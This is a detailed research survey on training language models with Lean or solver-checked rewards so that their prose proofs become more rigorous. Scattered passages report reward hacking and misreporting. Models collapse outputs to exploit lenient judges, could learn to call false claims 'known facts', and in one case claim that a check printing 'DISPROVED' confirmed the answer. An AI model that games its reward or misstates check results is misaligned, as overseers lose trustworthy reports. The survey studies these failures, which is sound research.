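The author's sentence in the example also has a clear meaning, so "ambiguity" is not quite the right word for its fault. It relies on an existence claim that the author never proved, and a rigorous author would prove that claim first. The theorem shows that no autoformalizer can always settle such omissions, and a reward for rigor shouldn't require it to. The default value of 0 is a more practical concern, because it can hide a missing existence proof in ordinary mathematics.

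### Ways to widen the gap

Most of the failures above come from letting the autoformalizer prove the theorem by any method. *ProofFlow* (2025) instead translates each step into its own lemma, with only the premises that the step uses. For the wrong factorization, one lemma would state that x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every real x, and Lean would never accept a proof of that. Step-by-step translation can therefore catch false claims very well, provided the autoformalizer copies them faithfully.

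*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12,784 reasoning steps, each in a valid and a deliberately spoiled version. It counted a "silent correction" whenever a spoiled step became a provable statement. Some of these were subtle. For example, one autoformalizer treated the unknown in 3ˣ = 5 as a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the spoiled step became provable, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. Among four specialized autoformalizers, the one that did best on valid steps also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. General-purpose models made fewer silent corrections.

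Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the more faithful models in that test, yet it reverted more than 90% of the altered numbers and symbols in the proofs that Gui and colleagues gave it. A plausible reason is that Cornish and colleagues asked only for a formal statement of each step, while Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that compiles. Separating translation from proving seems to help, but it doesn't prevent every mistranslation. Guo and colleagues separated them too, and their system still mistranslated 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. One common cause was a slip, such as a missing transpose, that kept the statement from compiling until the system corrected it.

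Missing cases and unjustified steps are harder to catch because a strong prover can supply what the proof left out, even if it can use only the stated premises for each lemma. To catch these gaps, a developer has to limit what the prover may do at each step, for example by letting it combine the stated cases but not add new ones.

LeanSide has a limit of this kind. Its library marks the lemmas that students in the course should write out. If the prover needs more than one of them for a single step, the student gets a warning about a large jump, and if it needs more than two to finish the whole proof, the system treats the proof as incomplete. Students can therefore be penalized for writing "clearly" instead of giving an argument. But people had to label the lemmas for each problem, and the right limit depends on the audience. If the limit is too strict, sound proofs fail for omitting routine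 details.

The best evidence that step-by-step translation can detect all three faults comes from Euclidean geometry. Mao and colleagues' system, Pistis, matches each sentence of a proof to a formal statement, in order, before trying to prove the statements. Euclid shows that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by supposing that one side is greater and writing "Let AB be greater", which covers only one of two cases. Pistis requires a proof of the unstated symmetry between them. Across three books of the *Elements*, Mao and colleagues marked 33 assumptions that needed further justification, 17 other gaps and two wrong citations. They also refuted an AI-written proof that wrongly claimed an angle was a right angle.

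This care is expensive. A person or a language model has to check that the formal statements match the sentences, and proving the statements cost $15.60 per successful proof in one comparison. At that price, the 256,000 responses in the training run described earlier would cost about $4 million. Mao and colleagues also argue that a formal proof can't be completely faithful to the prose, because it has to fill some gaps the prose leaves.

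Restricting the policy's phrasing would take fewer resources. If the policy had to use fixed sentence forms and declare its variables, an ordinary program could translate the proof without repairing it, so false claims would stay false. Fewer sound steps would fail because of ambiguity. The rules could also require a reason for every inference and a complete list for every case analysis, so this remedy could in principle address all three faults. But the policy would be learning to write in a language between ordinary prose and Lean, and any improvement in its proofs would still have to transfer to ordinary prose.

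Penalizing departures from the text would still let the policy write normally. Suppose a second model compares the Lean proof with the prose, catches 90% of repairs and wrongly flags 10% of faithful translations. If every accepted flawed proof had relied on a repair, b would fall from 0.6 to 0.06, while a would fall only from 0.7 to 0.63, leaving a gap of 0.57 between them. The comparison could check for added reasons and cases as well as corrected claims. Developers could measure its accuracy in advance by planting errors and deleting justifications, as Gui and colleagues did.

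Language models can be poor judges of whether a Lean translation is faithful to the original. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta relied mainly on AI checks when it translated 26 textbooks into Lean in 2026. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find one of these statements without a fatal error.

Even so, Lean has an advantage over a language model that grades prose directly, because confident writing has no effect on Lean's kernel. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved a response containing only a colon. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". A Lean-based reward is much harder to exploit, because a false claim can pass only if it is mistranslated into Lean.

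Guo and colleagues report a single case in which their system faithfully translated an incorrect step and then accepted it, because it had classified the step as an already known fact and doesn't check those. A policy trained against such a system could learn to present false claims as known facts, using phrases such as "as we already know".

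## Reinforcement learning experiments that formally check written reasoning

The most direct test would be to train a language model to write natural-language proofs of mathematical theorems, reward it when Lean accepts an autoformalizer's translation, and have independent graders mark its written proofs from before and after training. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

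Researchers have run parts of the experiment needed to test whether Lean-verified rewards make natural-language proofs more rigorous. Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, trained models with Lean's verdicts on translated reasoning, but reported gains only in final-answer accuracy. Chen and colleagues had a separate model judge the written reasoning, but on logic puzzles. The work that relies most heavily on Lean doesn't train a model to write prose proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* takes its rewards from Lean but uses no natural language, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean's labels to train a model that checks prose proofs.

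The closest evidence therefore comes mostly from logic puzzles. They are a convenient substitute for mathematics because their premises come with a formal version and a solver can decide within seconds whether a step follows, but they are much simpler.

### Proof-R1

In a typical puzzle, Jayceon has no raw talent. Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. If dedicated, Jayceon either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. Jayceon achieves success. Does Jayceon stay humble? The answer is no, because Jayceon must be dedicated and so cannot be both successful and humble.

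The puzzle belongs to ProverQA, a collection that a theorem prover and a language model generated together. Zhang and colleagues used this collection to train the solver-based system Proof-R1. The policy receives every premise in English and in logical notation. It reasons briefly in free prose, then writes a list of structured steps. For each step, it gives one formula as the conclusion, lists the premises and earlier steps used, and names the single inference rule applied.

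A program runs four checks on each step. It checks the format, uses the solver Z3 to test whether the conclusion follows from the cited formulas, and then checks that the step is an instance of the named rule. Finally, it rejects steps whose conclusion repeats an earlier one, restates a premise or is true in every situation. A step scores 0 if its format is broken, 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step fails one of the last two checks, and 1 if it passes all four.

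Only conclusions that pass the check can support later ones. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model inferred from the first two premises about Jayceon that Jayceon is *not* dedicated. Z3 rejected this, and the model's next step, that Jayceon stays humble, also failed because it cited the rejected conclusion. After training, the model derived that Jayceon is dedicated and then that Jayceon does not stay humble.

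The algorithm computes a step's advantage by subtracting a running average of recent scores for the same rule from the step's score, so each step is compared with others of similar difficulty. It then adds a second advantage for the final answer, computed across a group of outputs as in GRPO, but only to steps that the answer depends on. The program finds these steps by tracing the citations backward from the last step. The step scores have three times the weight of the answer.

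This design avoids several of the problems with translated proofs. The policy writes the formulas itself, so no autoformalizer can repair a false one, and a flawed formal step will almost never pass. The rule check also limits how much a step can skip. A true conclusion that needs several inferences will usually fail the check and score 0.3, which is roughly how a penalty for skipping steps with "clearly" would work. The check for repeats and restatements makes it harder to raise the score with trivial steps.

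Proof-R1 assigns advantages only to the text of the structured steps and gives the free reasoning before them a weight of zero, so that reasoning could become more rigorous only through transfer from the steps. Zhang and colleagues did not grade the free reasoning, so their results apply only to the formulas.

### What the solver's reward changed

The clearest results come from experiments that remove parts of the reward. This table shows how Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, performs on the hardest ProverQA puzzles. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from what it cites.

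| Training | Correct answers | Valid steps | Steps that pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Proof-R1 | 92.63% | 93.55% | 90.22% |
| Without the formal check | 90.28% | 82.52% | 57.73% |
| Without tracing which steps support the answer | 89.61% | 93.55% | 85.71% |

The formal check raised answer accuracy by only about 2 points, but it raised the share of valid steps by 11 points and the share that passed the rule check by 32. The gain in valid steps compounds over a chain of reasoning. If errors were independent, a five-step proof would be entirely valid about 72% of the time with the check and 38% without it.

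The comparison with ordinary training is less favorable to Proof-R1. Zhang and colleagues also trained the older Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same puzzles, in the same output format and for the same number of updates, but rewarded only the answer and the format. Across all difficulty levels, 68.1% of this model's steps were valid, compared with 70.2% for Proof-R1 and 67.6% before training. The difference was much larger on the rule check, where 41.2% of Proof-R1's steps passed, compared with 12.5% of the GRPO model's. For this weaker model, the solver's reward mostly taught it to take steps that match a named rule and did little to reduce invalid inferences. The reduction was larger on the hardest puzzles, where 58.7% of Proof-R1's steps were valid, compared with 48.9% of the GRPO model's.

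Zhang and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients of the two parts of the reward, which was 126.6° in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Above 90°, a small update that follows one gradient alone makes the other objective slightly worse. The combined update still helped both objectives in nearly every part of the network, but the angle suggests that training for correct answers doesn't automatically train valid steps, at least on these puzzles.

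To see whether the habit carries over to other problems, Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models, without further training, on 51 human-written puzzles from FOLIO. Some of the solutions need rules for "all" and "some" that never appeared in training, although the prompt lists them. Qwen3-8B's share of valid steps rose from 64.46% to 82.58%. Its accuracy rose from 88.89% to 90.85%, only three more correct answers out of 153.

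Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse pattern. Its accuracy on FOLIO rose from 49.67% to 62.75%, but its share of valid steps barely changed, from 68.97% to 69.30%. On ProofWriter, another set of puzzles, the share of valid steps rose in both models, from 77.07% to 97.57% in Qwen3-8B and from 66.42% to 72.96% in Qwen2.5-7B. Valid reasoning therefore transferred to new puzzles in both models, but much less in the weaker one. Two models are too few to tell whether model strength explains the difference.

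All these figures come from the same kind of check that trained the model, so the evidence may be circular. To address this, Zhang and colleagues rechecked 6,129 outputs with two other solvers and with the proof assistant Isabelle, and got identical pass rates. They also had GPT-5.5 judge 2,000 steps without telling it which model had written them or what the solver's results were. Its judgments matched the solver's results 99.7% of the time, after weighting.

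The pass rates are therefore almost certainly accurate for the formulas. But GPT-5.5 was given only formulas too, so its agreement is not evidence about the prose. Padding doesn't explain the rates, since Proof-R1's outputs on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 355 tokens (word fragments), the same as before training, while the GRPO model's grew to 836.

Checking with the solver added little training time. A hundred updates of Qwen3-8B took 4.86 hours, compared with 4.70 for plain GRPO. Mathematical proofs would take much more effort to check, because someone or something has to formalize the premises, which ProverQA supplies already formalized. Zhang and colleagues prove that a chain of valid steps guarantees the answer, but their proof assumes that the formal versions of the premises are faithful.

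Training also covers only eight rules of inference, such as deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B". None of them is proof by cases, induction or proof by contradiction. The experiment can provide some evidence about false claims and skipped steps, but almost none about missing cases.

### PRoSFI and an outside judge

Chen and colleagues' system, PRoSFI, uses nearly the same structured steps but gives one reward to the whole output, including the prose. It can check the steps with Lean's simple tactics or a solver such as Z3.

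Its evaluation is more useful here because a model that took no part in the training, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning. Chen and colleagues call an output sound if the answer is correct and the judge finds no error in the argument. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 769 puzzles from ProverQA, leaving out those whose answer is "uncertain", and tested it on held-out hard puzzles and on 128 even harder ones that they generated:

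| Reward | Correct, hard | Sound, hard | Correct, harder | Sound, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
| Answer and a Lean proof | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| Answer and structured steps (PRoSFI) | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

The first row is strong evidence against relying on final answers. Training with the final-answer reward raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 46% to 91%, but soundness only from 9% to 22%. The faults were often unjustified steps that sound reasonable in English. In one output, the model reasoned from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless", although the premises did not connect these words. In another, it concluded that a motivated person facing adversity had overcome it.

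The second row comes closer than any other result here to testing a Lean-verified reward on written reasoning. The policy reasoned in English, wrote a complete Lean proof and earned the full reward only if the answer was right and Lean accepted the proof. Soundness was 11 points higher than with the final-answer reward on the hard puzzles and slightly lower on the harder ones. (Chen and colleagues write that both accuracy and soundness fell, but their own table shows this only for the harder set.)

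This is weak evidence about Lean rewards in general because the model, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, wrote Lean very poorly. Only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard puzzles and 4.4% on the harder ones earned the full reward. A model that writes Lean fluently might learn much more from the same reward.

PRoSFI's improvement, from 22% to 76%, is the largest in any of these experiments, and a separate model judged the reasoning. In a published example, the trained model's prose cites each premise by its label, quotes the formula and names the rule. This is more rigorous than "selfless", although it reads more like a commentary on formulas than ordinary prose.

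It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the formal check. The PRoSFI prompt gives each premise in English and in logical notation and asks for small steps that each use fewer than five premises. The printed prompt for the final-answer baseline gives the premises only in English and asks for ordinary reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not report a run with the structured format and a final-answer reward, which would have separated the format's effect from the check's.

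Zhang and colleagues' comparison does hold the format constant, and PRoSFI did worse in it. With Qwen2.5-7B, 62.6% of PRoSFI's steps were valid, compared with 68.1% for GRPO with the answer and format reward. PRoSFI's code was not available, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The lower score does not refute the original result.

The rebuilt version was trained much more lightly, with a batch size of 8 instead of 64 and updates to only a small set of added parameters. It answered at most 40% of the hard puzzles correctly, while the original answered 93%. The test puzzles also differed, because Zhang and colleagues kept the "uncertain" ones. Still, the result suggests that the format may account for part of PRoSFI's gain.

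The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found them accurate, if a little strict. Of the ten PRoSFI outputs in the sample, five contained invalid deductions, three were fully correct, and two had minor faults such as the wrong name for a rule. Five in ten is a higher failure rate than the soundness score of 76% suggests. The sample is tiny and may include the harder puzzles, but a larger blind check by people would have been worthwhile.

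Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The formal check again improved the reasoning far more than the answers. With eight characters, one more than in training, soundness was 80.9% for PRoSFI and 47.9% for the final-answer reward, while accuracy was 97.4% and 94.3%, respectively.

### Checking ordinary sentences

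Proof-R1 and PRoSFI avoid translation by having the policy write formulas. Two other systems translate ordinary reasoning, which is closer to what a Lean-verified reward for mathematical prose would require.

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) scores each reasoning step by whether Isabelle can verify a formal version of it. It also uses a procedure called soft unification, which is meant to make the English less ambiguous before Isabelle checks the step. Soft unification can safely clarify what a word refers to, but it would hide an unjustified step if it supplied a link that the writer left out.

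*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each reasoning step into first-order logic and identifies the premises it needs, which can come from the source text, an earlier step or common sense. A solver then checks whether the step follows, while the premises stay in English so that a person can inspect them. This exposes hidden assumptions, which a plain pass or fail would not. But a step can pass because the system supplied a common-sense premise that the writer never stated.

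The four systems differ in what the check does during training:

| System | Who writes the formulas | What checks the steps | How the result enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-R1 | The policy | Z3 and a rule checker | A score for each step, plus credit for the answer |
| PRoSFI | The policy | Lean tactics or a solver | One reward for the whole output |
| LogicReward | An autoformalizer | Isabelle | Ranks outputs to make training pairs |
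| VeriCoT | A translating system | A solver | Selects examples and makes training pairs |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the last two use the results offline, building a fixed dataset in advance instead of scoring new outputs as the policy changes. VeriCoT, for example, fine-tunes a model on reasoning that passed the check, then uses direct preference optimization, which makes the better output of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Working offline takes less computation because each output needs only one translation. It also gives the policy fewer chances to learn phrasings that pass the check only because they are mistranslated, since the dataset doesn't change as the policy learns.

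Xu and colleagues' main result is that their 8-billion-parameter model answered more accurately than GPT-4o (by 11.6%) and o4-mini (by 2%) on tests of logical reasoning and of whether one sentence implies another. Feng and colleagues report that their check predicts whether the final answer is correct, and that training with it improves both validity and accuracy on logic, legal and biomedical questions. Neither set of tasks involves mathematical proofs. A gain in validity measured by the system's own check also has the same weakness as Proof-R1's pass rates, and is subject to translation errors as well.

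### Experiments scored on final answers

Leang and colleagues' experiment uses a suitable reward for reinforcement learning, replacing human preferences with the results of Lean's checks on the reasoning. A model translates the reasoning into Lean and revises the translation when it fails, which raised the share of translations that Lean could run from 60% to 87%. Training on only 3,508 samples raised accuracy by 5.56 points for Mistral-7B on MultiArith, 6.00 for Llama-2-7B on SVAMP and 3.55 for Llama-3.1-8B on AQuA.

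All three benchmarks consist of word problems with short answers, so the gains don't show whether the models' explanations improved. The higher execution rate doesn't show this either, because repeated revision can also get flawed reasoning to execute.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Reason Formally*, asked whether a model already trained to prove theorems in Lean could help with ordinary problems without further training. Their pipeline rewrites a question such as "find the smallest C" as the theorem that a smallest C exists, translates it into Lean, and gives both versions to Kimina-Prover. The prover tends to solve the original question in prose before writing any Lean, so another model can extract the answer from that prose.

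The pipeline solved 89.80% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 85.20% for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. On a set of 83 American competition problems, it solved 84.34%, compared with 79.52% for Qwen3-8B, a difference of four problems. Without the specialized prover, the pipeline still solved 88.3% of MATH-500, so most of the gain there came from its other parts.

These scores are especially poor evidence of rigor, because a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts produces the right answer, even if the other 15 arguments are bad. Wang and colleagues also found that the prover could not give its answers in the usual format, which they attribute to its training on Lean. This is weak evidence that Lean training can make a model worse at communicating in ordinary language.

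In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) formally checked the steps in models' written solutions. The check disproved 52.4% of the steps in solutions with a wrong final answer, and 39.3% of the steps even in solutions with a correct one.

In one example, Alice scores higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. A model concluded that Diana scores higher than Bob, but that does not follow from these facts.

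The 39.3% figure probably overestimates bad reasoning, because some steps must have been mistranslated. When Cao and colleagues later built their training data, the best of three translating models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a fully matching set of checks for only 68.9% of sampled solutions. But even if half the disproved steps were translation errors, about one step in five would be wrong in solutions that earn full marks for the answer.

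The policy writes a reasoning step, then a short Python program that checks or calculates something, and receives the result before it continues. Cao and colleagues describe this as penalizing fallacies along the way. Given the findings above, it is surprising that their reward formula has no term for the result of a check, so a policy can ignore a failed check and still earn full reward if its answer is correct. In the simplest case, a well-formatted output earns 4 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, with small deductions for length, undefined tags and too many programs, and a larger penalty for broken formatting.

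An earlier version of the model ignored a failed check. When asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, it proposed 81, which is not a cube, and wrote a program to verify this. The program printed "DISPROVED", but the model then wrote that, on closer inspection, the check had confirmed 81. The right answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. A reward for heeding the check would have directly penalized ignoring its result, whereas the actual reward penalizes the response only because the answer is wrong.

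The models did get better at answering. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.9% after training with the checks and 37.0% after training on the same data without them. Nearly all of this difference existed before reinforcement learning, when the scores were 49.8% and 36.3%. The programs can also do arithmetic and algebra, so part of the gain may come from their calculations rather than their checks.

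Cao and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the reasoning itself improved. During reinforcement learning, the share of steps that a language model classified as "satisfiable" based on the program's output rose from 14.7% at update 20 to 17.0% at update 60. They treat satisfiable steps as proven correct, but a satisfiable claim only has to be consistent with the premises, not follow from them. "Diana beats Bob" is satisfiable, yet it is an unjustified step that a rigorous proof must avoid. Proof-R1 uses a stricter test, which checks whether a claim must be true given the premises.

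Their own figures also show that a rise in accuracy implies little about the steps. Suppose accuracy rises from 37.0% to 51.9%, while the share of disproved steps stays at 39.3% in correct solutions and 52.4% in incorrect ones. If all solutions have the same number of steps, the overall share of disproved steps would fall by only 2 points, from 47.6% to 45.6%. That drop would come entirely from the larger number of correct answers, and the reasoning behind a correct answer would be no more reliable than before.

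## Training reports from Lean provers

Developers have used Lean-verified rewards on the largest scale to train provers, models that write Lean code. If this training makes a model's natural-language proofs more rigorous, the effect should be easiest to find in provers. But their developers have mostly measured how many theorems the models can prove in Lean, rather than the rigor of their natural-language proofs.

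### What earned the reward and what improved

The best-known early prover is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it worked on the non-geometry problems in Lean, while a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the geometry. *From Solvers to Research* recounts that experts first translated the problems into formal language, and that the two systems together earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof, which its developers later described in Nature, proposes one tactic at a time and gets Lean's response after each. Its output is a list of tactics, with no natural-language argument to grade.

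DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, both from 2025, reason at length and then submit a complete Lean proof. The open version of Kimina-Prover's training code, Numina's *kimina prover rl*, uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for each output whose code Lean verifies. It adds a reward for the output's format and a turn in which the model can correct its errors. A format reward can require the reasoning to appear in the right place, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is correct.

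*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with expert iteration, in which developers repeatedly train a model on those of its own proofs that pass an automated check. According to the model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reposted, the version with 8 billion parameters matches the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems. This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but the comparison covers only writing Lean.

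*Seed-Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes a model trained with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts its finished proof and −1 otherwise. The model begins by reasoning in natural language, then searches Mathlib, runs Python programs and submits lemmas to Lean one at a time, keeping those that pass. Over more than 1,000 updates, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. With two helper models, it solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam competition problems.

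The prover's outputs also shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000 during training. The ByteDance team suggest that it learned to use its tools more strategically, with less trial and error. That is plausible, but the written reasoning could also have become terser and harder to follow. The team's benchmarks are all formal, so they don't show which of these happened.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a stronger and much cheaper prover. In one training environment, the model must prove or disprove a theorem and can revise its attempt after each of Lean's error messages. In another, it edits files and runs commands, and a separate tool verifies the final result. Leanstral solved every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 now in PutnamBench, at about $4 per problem, compared with Mistral AI's estimate of at least $300 for Seed-Prover 1.5. By the end of September 2026, several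 other systems had reported solving all 672, according to leaderboard figures in *Numina Fuse* (2026). The best provers therefore have little or no room to improve their scores on these benchmarks, which don't measure how well the same models write prose proofs.

### Where Seed-Prover gets its prose

The ByteDance system does use natural-language proofs, but a model other than the prover writes them. The team adapted that model from its general-purpose Doubao-Seed-1.6. Another model turns each prose proof into a Lean sketch, a main argument that relies on lemmas with "sorry" in place of their proofs. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma.

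The reward for the sketch model depends partly on the written proof. The natural-language prover first looks for false lemmas, and the sketch is rejected if it finds any. A language model then judges, among other things, how well the sketch matches the written proof and whether it makes the problem easier. The reward is 1 if the sketch has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and scores at least 0.7 with the judge, and −1 otherwise.

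This reward discourages the sketch model from departing from the prose, but it can't improve the prose, which the model receives as input. If the Lean prover later disproves a lemma, the system revises the sketch. The ByteDance team doesn't describe any step that trains the natural-language prover on Lean's results. Their system uses prose to help the model write Lean, while this report is about whether Lean-verified rewards make the prose more rigorous.

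They chose this design because natural-language provers were outperforming formal ones by late 2025. They compare AlphaProof, which scored 56% on PutnamBench, with DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to write proofs from language-model graders instead of Lean and achieved a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam. Rigorous natural-language proofs evidently don't require a Lean-verified reward, although one might still help.

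### Credit for a plan that Lean never reads

When a single model writes both the plan and the code, the reward does affect the prose. Suppose a model plans to prove that 6 divides n³ − n using the false rule about products of divisors, but writes a valid Lean proof that checks all six remainders. If two of eight attempts pass, GRPO gives every token of this output an advantage of +1.73, including the tokens that state the false rule. Another attempt might begin with a careful plan but fail because of a misspelled lemma name, and every token of that plan would get −0.58.

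Such accidents tend to average out over many attempts. The effect on the model's planning then depends on how much a sound plan raises the chance that the code will pass. On an easy theorem, Lean's automation may fill in most of the proof, so that the code passes 80% of the time after a sound plan and 75% after an unsound one. On a hard theorem, where the code needs the plan, the figures might be 30% and 2%. If half the plans are sound, a sound plan's average advantage exceeds an unsound plan's by 0.12 on the easy theorem and by 0.76 on the hard one. In this example, the model learns to plan soundly almost entirely from the hard theorem.

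The ByteDance team's selection of problems should help in this respect. Before reinforcement learning, they removed every theorem that the model had proved more than three times in a test run. They also used an algorithm that estimates a separate advantage for each token, so a plan could lose credit at the point where it goes wrong. But those estimates are about whether Lean will accept the final proof. A false statement that the code ignores does not make acceptance less likely, so the plan should lose little credit for it.

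A system can depart from the written argument deliberately. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes a system that turns prose proofs into Lean. For number theory problems whose variables have a limited range, its retry prompts include advice to ignore the original proof and check every case. This is sensible if the aim is a valid Lean proof, but in training the prose would get credit for a proof it did not contribute to.

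Even when the Lean code follows the plan closely, the plan can have gaps that the model fills in the code, much as an autoformalizer does. The reward therefore discourages false claims that make the code fail, but it does little to encourage writing out justifications or listing every case in the plan.

### Rewards for single tactics

Kim and Yun's *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* scores each tactic to make the reward more precise. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. If not, the tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average success rate from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only for the tactic's first token, which is normally its name.

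With two successes in eight attempts, the first token of each tactic in an accepted proof gets 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = 2.48. In a failed proof, a tactic before the first error gets −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25) = −0.88, and the tactic that causes the error gets −0.93. A valid step in a failed proof is penalized almost as much as the mistake itself, and most of the signal still comes from whether the whole proof passed.

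The gains were correspondingly small. With 64 attempts per theorem, the tactic rewards raised the score of STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F. Ordinary GRPO raised it about half as much. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, the score rose from 17.2% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but stayed at about 19% with 64. Kim and Yun's models wrote only Lean, so the experiment could not have measured any change in natural-language proofs.

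One of Kim and Yun's examples shows a model learning to skip fewer steps, at least in Lean. In a problem from the 1960 olympiad, the original model tried to prove the bound x < 45/8 with a single call to "nlinarith", a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, and failed. After training, the model proved some intermediate facts first, and the same tactic then succeeded. Kim and Yun rightly call their examples anecdotal. Which steps a model can skip also depends on what Lean's automation can prove, regardless of what a human reader would need.

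A short time limit on Lean's check may work against rigor in prose proofs. Kim and Yun found that limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30 seconds. They suspect that a short limit steers the model toward concise proofs by discarding complicated ones. Conciseness is useful in Lean code that has to run quickly, but filling the gaps in a prose proof usually makes it longer.

### Informal questions next to Lean tasks

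In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested provers inside and outside Lean. Their benchmark has 321 university-level problems, 298 of them with Lean statements, and many also come with informal questions. One problem is to prove a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach one of two boundaries. The direct-answer version requires only the formula. The multiple-choice version is to pick which of five results would be most useful, and the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem.

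| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after supervised training | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 11.3% | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
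| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |

The first three rows follow one model through its training, and Lean's results supplied the reward in the reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy on direct answers rose by about 5 points in that stage, but this could easily be chance rather than a small transfer from Lean to ordinary mathematics. The percentages fit a set of 81 questions, which would make the gain four questions. The same model was also tested with a search method for Lean proofs attached, which should hardly affect direct answers, yet the score was 42.0%.

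The other changes are larger. Supervised training before the reinforcement learning cut the multiple-choice score by 20 points. The two Goedel provers, both older than Goedel-Prover-V2, did about as well on multiple choice as random guessing among five options and got almost none of the direct answers right. Yuan and colleagues attribute these low scores to specialization in Lean. Trouble with the answer format, which Wang and colleagues noticed in Kimina-Prover, may be part of the reason. Either way, these models would be poor choices for writing prose proofs.

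None of the informal tasks requires a proof, so the benchmark can show that skill in Lean does not always match skill at informal tasks, but not whether Lean training changes the rigor of a written argument.

Yuan and colleagues also gave four models hints before a Lean task, using the multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. The hints helped the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 but substantially reduced the scores of the two Goedel provers. This counts against the idea that a model's prose and Lean code rely on the same understanding, because if they did, telling a prover which theorem to use should not make its Lean proofs worse.

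A less pessimistic explanation is that these provers had little practice with such prompts. The ByteDance team's reinforcement learning included tasks that supply a natural-language proof sketch along with the formal statement, and their full system relies on written proofs. The harm from hints may therefore come from how developers trained some early provers rather than from Lean-verified rewards in general.

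Successful Lean proofs often need little argument. When Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 as an agent with tools such as library search and feedback from Lean, it proved 21 theorems it had failed to prove without them. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short and had no intermediate lemmas, and some just applied a library result close to the theorem. Finding such a result gives a model little practice in explaining a long argument.

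### Explanations that don't match verified claims

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) studied whether an explanation has to agree with the verified claim next to it. Their models write a short explanation, then a claim that a program can check. During training, a small classifier predicts the program's verdict from the model's internal activations, averaged over the explanation. An added loss term trains the model to make this prediction easier.

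In the Lean setting, the classifier predicts whether Lean accepts a proof of a simple theorem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 examples. With the added loss, the classifier was correct every time. Two versions without it scored 49% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

This doesn't mean the model had learned to judge proofs. When the researchers paired a correct proof with an explanation of why it fails, or a broken proof with a favorable explanation, the classifier followed the explanation every time and matched the proof's actual status only 1% of the time. The explanations also came from small pools of stock phrases, so the classifier may have learned only which phrases go with acceptance.

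In the other main experiment, the model made twelve kinds of claims about computer programs, such as how their running time grows. The average coupling between the explanation's activations and the correct claims was 98.6% with the added loss and 28.6% without it. But the explanations described unrelated algorithms. For a program that sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest element, the model correctly labeled the running time as proportional to n², but its prose described adding up a list in a single pass. In a controlled rerun, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

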